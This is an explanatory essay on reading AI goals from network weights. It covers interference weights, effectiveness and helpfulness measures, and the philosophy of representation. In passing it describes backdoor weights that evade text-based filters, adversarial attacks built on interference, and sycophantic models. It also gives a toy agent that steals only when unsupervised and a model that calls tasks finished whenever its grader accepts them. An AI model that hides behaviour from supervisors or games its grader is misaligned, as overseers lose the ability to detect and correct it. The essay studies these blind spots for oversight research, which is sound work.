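|---|---|
| Token or position → output score | 21.0 million |
| Token or position → feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature → output score | 16.8 million |
| Token or position → attention → output score | 83.9 million |
| Token or position → attention → feature | 83.9 million |
| Pairs that determine attention | 104.9 million |

The model's 2.9 million parameters expand into these roughly 331 million virtual weights. The weight from IN to "utions" is of the first kind, so a badly trained transcoder can't have caused it.

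To find out which weights matter, the researchers measured two things. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, on average over a large amount of text, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. For a direct weight w from one token to another, the formula is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is 1 when the first token is the current one and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gives the second token. Suppose one weight from IN is 3, but its target has a probability of only 0.00001 whenever IN appears. Each appearance of IN then contributes 0.000045. If another weight is 2 and its target has a probability of 0.1, each appearance contributes 0.18, which is 4,000 times as much. The analyst can read w from the matrices, but the average depends on the text, and knowing what the tokens stand for doesn't supply it.

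Helpfulness is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises, on average, when one removes the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. For a direct weight, the change in loss each time the first token appears is

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ))

plus w if the second token really does come next. For a positive weight, the logarithm is always negative. Since "utions" never comes next after IN, the model never gets the extra w, and removing this weight lowers the loss slightly every time.

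The weight from IN to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from IN, because other parts of the model usually push the score of "utions" down. When the researchers sorted the weights from IN by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E", the letter that completes ACETYLCHOLIN, came second. The other top tokens were also upper-case endings pronounceable after IN.

These measurements take a lot of text. Turner, Wu and Batson estimated effectiveness on about 537 million tokens and measured the helpfulness of a random sample of weights on a billion tokens, though they had trained the model on only about 98 million. Helpfulness is especially hard to estimate because a typical weight improves the prediction in some places and worsens it in others, so its average effect is close to zero.

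An analyst without a dataset could sample text from the model, since a language model's output resembles its training data. Sampling would still require forward passes, and the sample would contain little of what the model rarely generates.

### Large weights that are useful and large weights that are not

Sorting by size works well for one feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the scores of the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights lower the scores of European word fragments such as "fran". The large positive weights are also very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. An analyst with only the weights and the vocabulary would have read this feature correctly.

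Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script, and these connections are ineffective and harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some harmful weights stay among the helpful ones near the top. An analyst who looked only at the size of the weights would probably have concluded that the feature responds to Arabic.

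A third feature activates strongly on newlines in blocks of code and weakly on some other whitespace. Its weights suggest something quite different, because the largest positive ones come from positions in the text, the weight from the newline token is small, and the most negative ones come from whitespace tokens.

The large position weights mislead because attention also brings in information about position, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The feature is activated by evidence of program code, such as "public" or ");", which attention collects from earlier in the text. Attention collects similar amounts of this evidence at newlines and at other whitespace, but the negative weights mean that much more of it is required to activate the feature at other whitespace than at a newline. So the small weight and the negative weights explain the behavior here, and they were at the top of the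 list when Turner, Wu and Batson sorted by effectiveness.

WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, could make the same kind of mistake. Its size threshold would let through a connection like the one to "utions", and its forward passes can't test the tokens a feature promotes.

### How many weights a model can lose

If most of the 331 million virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner, Wu and Batson removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every stage. Expendable weights are therefore much easier to identify from text than from their size.

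However, many of the remaining weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though some of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Accounting for 99% would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million.

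In the sample, the combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. The most effective weights of each kind were all helpful, and each helped at least ten times as much as any weight harmed. In the middle of the range, though, effectiveness can't separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that no better way of scoring individual weights would make this model much simpler. They think describing the model in other units might help. For example, if the model treats many tokens alike because they all end words, one connection between groups of tokens could replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. Finding such groups would be a different task from removing interference.

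The number of weights that matter also depends on the behavior in question. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning's changes to the weights of the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by how much they contribute to refusing requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove the refusals while keeping the model's other abilities. To learn the ranking, though, they needed examples of the model's answers and a judge to identify the refusals.

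### Weighting connections by how often features meet

Before they had these measures, researchers at Anthropic used a cheaper correction for larger models. They had noticed that many virtual weights join features that never activate together across millions of tokens. Their correction, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), multiplies the virtual weight V from feature i to feature j by a statistic from a dataset:

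V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two features' activations. The fraction is roughly how active the first feature is when the second is active. If V is 3 but the two features are never active together, the result is 0. If V is 0.2 and the first feature has an activation of 5 whenever the second is active, the result is 1. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this correction removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list and left more connections that people could interpret.

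As the second case shows, the correction can raise a tiny weight far above a large one. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the statistics and may barely reflect the original weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say this is why the method is sensitive to the choice of dataset. If the dataset contained no computer code, for example, every connection between two features that activate only on code would get a value of 0, however important it is to a programmer using the model.

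A different problem arises when one feature reliably switches another off. The two are never active together, so the correction gives their connection a value of 0 even though the connection works as it should. Turner, Wu and Batson reduce this problem for connections to features by calculating what the receiving feature's activation would have been without the weight. They consider effectiveness an improvement on TWERA, but say that the two measures are quite similar and that better units would help more than a better score. Calculating effectiveness and helpfulness for every connection in a large model also takes too much computation.

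### Describing a single weight by the text on which it matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim start from text instead of the vocabulary. They set one of a model's original weights to zero, run the model on a collection of text and find the places where its predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. For one weight in a model of Python code, the best guess was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

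They test a guess by restoring the weight only where the function returns "true", and then only where it returns "false". If the description is good, the first restoration recovers nearly all of the lost performance and the second almost none. They also reject any function that returns "true" at more than half of the positions, because one that returns "true" nearly everywhere would pass the first test without explaining anything.

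They tried this on two sparse models, in which training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to be zero, and on two ordinary dense ones. The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights they sampled:

| Model | Passes on the same text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
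| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the apparent successes in the dense models disappeared when the text changed. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights came from differences that persisted across texts, compared with 85% to 90% in the sparse models. The rest came from the choice of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their results for neurons in BERT also depended on the choice of text. Adding a dataset to an analysis of weights can therefore bring back the problem that led some researchers to study weights.

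A weight's effect can depend on the context as well as the current token. One weight in the Python model affects whether the model closes a quotation. The same quotation mark can open or close a string, and only the earlier tokens show which. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, far below the pass mark of 0.75. When descriptions could also use the eight preceding tokens, the best score rose to 0.83.

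Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. They tested only on text similar to the models' training data, so it is unknown whether the descriptions would hold on unusual inputs.

### Statistics that the reader already knows

A person who knows English may distrust the connection from IN to "utions" without measuring anything, because no familiar word contains that sequence. But that judgment also relies on input statistics, which the person learned by reading. Likewise, the large weights of the Chinese feature look right only to someone who knows which characters tend to appear together.

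A language model that reads weights has the same kind of knowledge. Kundu trained three pairs of small language models based on Gemma 3 270M, each with one honest and one sycophantic model, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 their weights along with the embedding matrix and the vocabulary. Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts without running either one. In the earlier study by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was given the weights alone and failed at this task in all four attempts.

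So labels and weights can sometimes be enough when the reader already knows the language. The task was also easier than describing a single model from scratch. Both models in a pair started from the same weights, so they probably shared much of their interference, and comparing them would have made it easier to ignore. Claude also had only two models to choose between, and the difference to look for was already known.

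### What filtering by text can hide

Interference weights may be noise with respect to training, but the model still uses them. Whenever IN appears, the model adds the direct weight for "utions" to that token's score. Turner, Wu and Batson accept that these weights are a real part of the model's computation, and say only that analysts should interpret large ones carefully.

The pentagon shows how an interference weight can become important. If A and C almost never occur together in ordinary text, the connections that let them jointly activate B have almost no effect on the network's average error, and a filter based on that text would remove them. But someone could activate B without including it by writing a text that contains both A and C. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes such attacks. Interference stays manageable on natural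 inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can combine features in ways that natural data never does.

Olah and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples. They would like to separate interference from the useful weights so that researchers can study it when it is relevant. For alignment, they think the useful weights probably matter much more, since training had no reason to favor the interference. But they aren't fully convinced that researchers can ignore interference, and they suggest that the whole project of understanding a model from its weights may depend on this question.

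The weights behind a backdoor are helpful on the training text, which included the trigger, so they aren't interference. But if the trigger never appears in the analyst's own 537 million tokens, s is 0 throughout for any weight that starts from the trigger, and the weight's effectiveness is therefore 0 too. The filter would put these weights among the first to remove, and removing them would not change the loss on ordinary text.

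Instead of deleting weights, an analyst can use the text only to sort them, and then investigate the large weights that the text never uses. For IN and "utions", the analyst would look for a text that ends in IN and in which the rest of the model doesn't lower the score of "utions". But the list of weights to investigate would be very long, because even in this one-layer model, about 230 million weights, or 70%, can be removed with almost no effect.

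## What the borrowed mapping means for claims about a system's goals

A system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly elsewhere, which is one reason researchers such as Kabra and colleagues look for evidence in the weights. Ideally, they could identify a system's goals without relying on its observed behavior. But most ways of interpreting weights require knowing what the inputs and outputs stand for, and if that knowledge came from watching the system, the evidence from the weights would not be independent of the evidence from behavior.

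### The same weights with different sensors

Consider an invented agent. For each object in a room, it receives three numbers and calculates

score = −0.1 × (channel 1) + 0 × (channel 2) + 2 × (channel 3)

It then moves to the object with the highest score. Channel 1 comes from a distance sensor and channel 2 from a brightness sensor. Channel 3 comes from a detector that gives 1 for coins and 0 for everything else. The room contains a coin five steps away and a wall two steps away. If engineers replace the coin detector with a wall detector and change nothing else, the agent goes somewhere else:

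| | Score of the coin | Score of the wall | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 3 detects coins | 1.5 | −0.2 | the coin |
| Channel 3 detects walls | −0.5 | 1.8 | the wall |

An analyst with only the weights can learn that the agent favors high values on channel 3, that it accepts up to 20 extra units on channel 1 for one extra unit on channel 3, and that it ignores channel 2. These preferences hold for any readings the sensors could produce, including untested ones. But the analyst can't learn that the agent collects coins, because that depends on the wire to the detector.

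Even the word "favors" depends on a connection, here between the network's output and the motors. If the motors took the agent to the object with the lowest score, the same weights would make it avoid coins. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a general version of this limit. Explanations of a network's inner workings cover the model, but the larger system that acts in the world may choose among the model's outputs, give it tools or combine it with other models.

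Some alignment researchers object to weight-based work on similar grounds. They argue that knowing the weights of a classifier that separates A from B isn't enough to tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another. For example, the invented agent would be harmless in a game about coins but dangerous in a car whose channel 3 detected pedestrians.

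The same researchers doubt that anyone could find out from weights that a system lacks a value it ought to have. An analyst could do this more easily for anything that has its own channel. If channel 2 detected people in the agent's path, its weight of zero would show that the agent does nothing to avoid them. But if no channel detects people, nothing in the weights reveals the omission, and the analyst has to know which channels the system should have had.

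Activations can mislead people about goals too, even though researchers record them on inputs they know. If every coin in the training rooms happened to be bright, the readings on channel 2 would predict coins perfectly, and someone who looked only at recorded activations might conclude that the agent finds coins by their brightness, which the weight of zero rules out.

Sparse autoencoders can have a related problem. If a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, an autoencoder trained on its activations will tend to find four features, one per combination, because then only one has to be active at a time. Later layers may still use color and shape separately, which the first layer's activations would not show. Researchers who favor studying parameters argue that the weights contain the network's whole functional structure, while activations also reflect patterns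 in the data that the network never uses. On this view, an analyst needs the weights to find which differences between inputs a system acts on, and also needs the input labels to say what those differences are.

### What would make channel 3 stand for coins

Philosophers use "content" to mean what an internal state is about. On a simple causal theory, channel 3 is about whatever raises its value, so its content changes from coins to walls as soon as the engineers swap the detectors.

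Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* why many philosophers reject this theory. A horse in poor light may trigger the brain state that dogs usually trigger. If content is whatever causes the state, the state would seem to represent dogs or badly lit horses, and it could never be mistaken. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it applies to the agent too. If its coin detector also outputs 1 for bottle caps, we could say that the agent pursues coins and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it pursues small shiny discs and makes none. The weights and wiring are the same under both descriptions.

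Teleological theories, associated especially with Ruth Millikan, solve this by tying content to function, and function to history. If training rewarded the agent for reaching coins, channel 3 has the function of indicating coins, and its response to a bottle cap is a mistake. On this view, just after the detector is swapped, the agent still pursues coins but mistakes walls for them. On the causal view, it now pursues walls. Both views predict that the agent will go to the same place, but the causal view depends on what the channel connects to now and the teleological view on what it connected to during training, and neither fact is in the weights.

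In Donald Davidson's thought experiment about how much history matters, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a human being. The copy has no evolutionary past, so on the classical version of the theory its states have no content. Landau and Keren prefer the view of Nicholas Shea, who agrees that the states have no content at first but thinks they can acquire it as the copy interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote without training is a partial real-life case, because it has no training history but does have a designer and a purpose.

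### Why structure alone is not enough

According to structural theories, internal states represent things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. If this mirroring were enough, an analyst might be able to work out a system's goals without knowing its wiring.

The classic objection is in Newman (1928), *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman describes four people whose acquaintance forms a ring: A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A. But any four things form a ring under some relation, because we can define a relation by listing the pairs it holds between. If we know only that some relation gives a set of things a certain structure, we have learned how many things there are and almost nothing else. Likewise, the agent's ranking of ten objects trivially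 mirrors an ordering of ten coins, ten walls or ten of anything.

Weights are more informative than this, because Newman's objection doesn't apply to structure under what he calls "a given, definite, relation". A weight of 2 on channel 3 describes such a relation, since raising the input by 1 raises the score by 2. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* defends a similar response, in which the structure rests on real physical relations. This response requires giving up pure structuralism. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, describes a reading of Newman on which we know how objects are related but not which objects they are. This closely fits an analyst with unlabeled weights, who knows a lot about the agent but not that it is after coins.

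Finding the same structure in many networks doesn't supply the missing part. Measurements suggest that models organize their activations more similarly as they get larger, and supporters of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" think this happens because the models are all approximating the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that such similarity can't show what any of the models represents. They also cite later work in which much of the similarity disappeared after a correction for chance. The coin agent and the wall agent go after different things even though their weights are identical.

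Matching structures are so common that most defenders of structural theories also require the system to exploit the match. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement into causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that the internal pattern affects later processing. If neurons differed slightly in color, their colors might happen to match something in the world, but they wouldn't affect the brain's processing. Success relevance means that the match helps explain why the system succeeds. Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

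Weights are good evidence of what a system is causally sensitive to. Because the weight on channel 2 is zero, the agent doesn't respond to that channel, whatever it stands for. What is relevant to the system's success depends on its environment, its tasks and, in Williams's view, its training history, none of which an analyst can get from the weights.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also think that structure is too easy to find to determine content, but they allow an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose relations to other expressions may be all there is to their meaning. In a network that works only with 0s and 1s, even these relations don't quite determine the meaning. A neuron that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 stands for "true". If 0 stands for "true", the same neuron's output is true whenever at least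 one input is, so it computes "or". In a model of English, other facts about how people use the two words would probably determine which is which.

### From words to things

For a language model, the mapping has two parts. The tokenizer connects a number to the word "coin", and something else has to connect that word to actual coins.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have a thought experiment about the second part. A very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one islander. It may write sensibly about coconuts, but it has never encountered one and cannot connect the signals with the fruit. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

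Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the model has an indirect causal link to coconuts, because the people who wrote its training text had dealt with them. Most of us can think about enriched uranium in a similar way, even though we have only heard or read about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also finds no special barrier to language models representing the world, if representing is a matter of carrying information.

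History is harder to supply. In ordinary pretraining, a prediction succeeds if it matches the next token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this changes when developers fine-tune a model on human ratings that reward truthful answers, because success then depends partly on how the world is. (They think that examples in a prompt can sometimes have a similar, temporary effect.)

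Williams takes a similar view and gives an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model whose task is to predict text is still right to call Warsaw the capital, but one whose task is to give true answers is now wrong. In principle, these two models could have exactly the same weights, like the agents with different detectors.

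So translating weights into words can leave a system's goal undetermined. If an assistant's weights promote "true" and "correct", the assistant may be aiming at the facts, at what people usually write or at whatever its raters accept. These aims would lead to the same answer most of the time, and we can't use the tokenizer to tell them apart.

### Knowing the labels without watching the system

Relying on a borrowed mapping doesn't make evidence from weights behavioral. Engineers can draw the diagram of an agent's sensors before they train it, and developers normally fix a language model's tokenizer before training the model. The system hasn't done anything at that point, so neither the diagram nor the tokenizer can contain information about its behavior.

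A change to the invented agent shows what this is worth. Let channel 2 detect other people's wallets, and let a new channel 4 give 1 whenever a supervisor is in the room. The agent also has one neuron, which adds

5 × ReLU(channel 2 − channel 4)

to the score. While the supervisor is there, the neuron receives at most 0 and adds nothing, so the agent collects coins. Once the supervisor leaves, a wallet gets 5 points from the neuron, while a coin gets 2 from its detector. Any number of supervised tests would fail to reveal this. An analyst with the weights and the diagram can work it out even if the agent has never taken a wallet.

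Without the diagram, the same analyst would see that a high value on channel 4 switches off a strong preference for channel 2. That might look suspicious, but it would also fit a robot that recharges when it needs to, if channel 2 detects a charging station and channel 4 indicates a full battery. The analyst needs the channel labels to tell theft from recharging, and can get them without observing any of the robot's choices.

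This reply is weaker in one respect for real systems. Without observing anything, engineers can label only the raw inputs, such as the amount of red at a pixel or a piece of a word. Goals such as collecting coins involve concepts that the network builds many layers later, where vocabulary projection is less reliable and nobody has a diagram. Even in the invented agent, "coin detector" is only a name. If the detector is a trained network, somebody has to show it coins and bottle caps to find out what it responds to.

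Such a test does observe behavior, but only the coin detector's. If engineers trained the detector separately, the agent's goals can't affect the result. If they trained the whole system together, an analyst first has to find the part that detects coins, which may not exist as a separate part.

If, as teleological theories hold, what a system pursues depends on which actions earned rewards during training, an analyst may need to know how it acted in training to say whether it pursues coins or merely shiny discs. Predicting what the system will do next does not require that history.

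### Where behavior comes back in

Weight analysis also depends on observed behavior when it uses tools trained on recorded activations, such as transcoders. If researchers recorded the invented agent only while the supervisor was in the room, the wallet neuron would be at 0 in every recording. A replacement network trained on those recordings could leave the neuron out without losing accuracy on them. An analyst who read the replacement's weights would then miss the agent's interest in wallets, just as the supervised tests would.

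Checks on an explanation can also have this blind spot. For example, WeightLens accepts a token only if that token activates a feature during a run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if it closely predicts the model's intermediate activations on inputs from some distribution of data. By this standard, an account of the agent that omits the wallet neuron is perfectly faithful for supervised rooms but badly wrong for other rooms.

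Some accounts of representation require runs from the start. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The information is a matter of statistics over the task's inputs:

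I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains when the activation h is known. Let Z be whether an object is a coin, and let h be the value of channel 3, the coin detector. If half of the objects are coins and the rest are walls, the channel provides one bit of information, which removes all the uncertainty. If every object is a coin, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the channel provides no information, even though the weights and the wiring are the same.

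With the wall detector, channel 3 also carries one bit about coins, because it is 0 for exactly the coins. The requirement of use distinguishes the two agents, and Harding tests it by removing the information and checking whether the system does its task worse. If channel 3 gave 0.5 for every object, either agent would go to the nearest one. In rooms where walls are sometimes closer, the coin agent would then collect fewer coins, while the wall agent would collect more, so the wall agent was not using the information to collect coins.

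By these criteria, nobody could establish from weights alone that a system represents coins, because a researcher has to choose the inputs, label them, run the system and decide what counts as doing the task well. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this dependence on a task for Harding's practical purposes, but argues that a general account of representation should avoid it.

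A run in Harding's sense is still different from watching a system under supervision. The researcher can set channel 4 to 0 and see what the agent does with a wallet, or do the same calculation on paper. Such runs share the weakness of ordinary tests only if the researcher never thinks to try the right input. In a small network, the researcher can use the weights to find which inputs to try. In a large one, interference weights would lead the researcher to a great many inputs that don't matter.

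When simulated behavior and weight analysis both depend on the same mapping, an error in it can make both misleading. For example, a diagram might wrongly list a coin detector on channel 3 of a robot that has a wall detector there. Engineers use the diagram to build a simulator, in which the robot's software collects coins. An analyst who reads the weights with the same diagram also concludes that the software favors coins. The two results agree, but the real robot drives into walls because its channel 3 detects walls.

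To see how much this could matter, suppose that tests miss a bad goal 10% of the time and weight readings miss it 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both then miss it 2% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a labeling error that defeats both methods, the figure rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. Improving either method would hardly help, since most of the remaining risk comes from the labels.

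A test in a real room would expose the faulty diagram at once, because the engineers could see the wall without using the robot's sensors. Swapped words in a language model's tokenizer would also be easy to notice in its output. A mistake about how words relate to the world is harder to catch. If a model has learned to call a task "finished" whenever its grader will accept the result, its answers and a word list from its weights may both suggest that it aims to finish tasks. Someone would have to check the work itself to see whether the tasks were actually finished.
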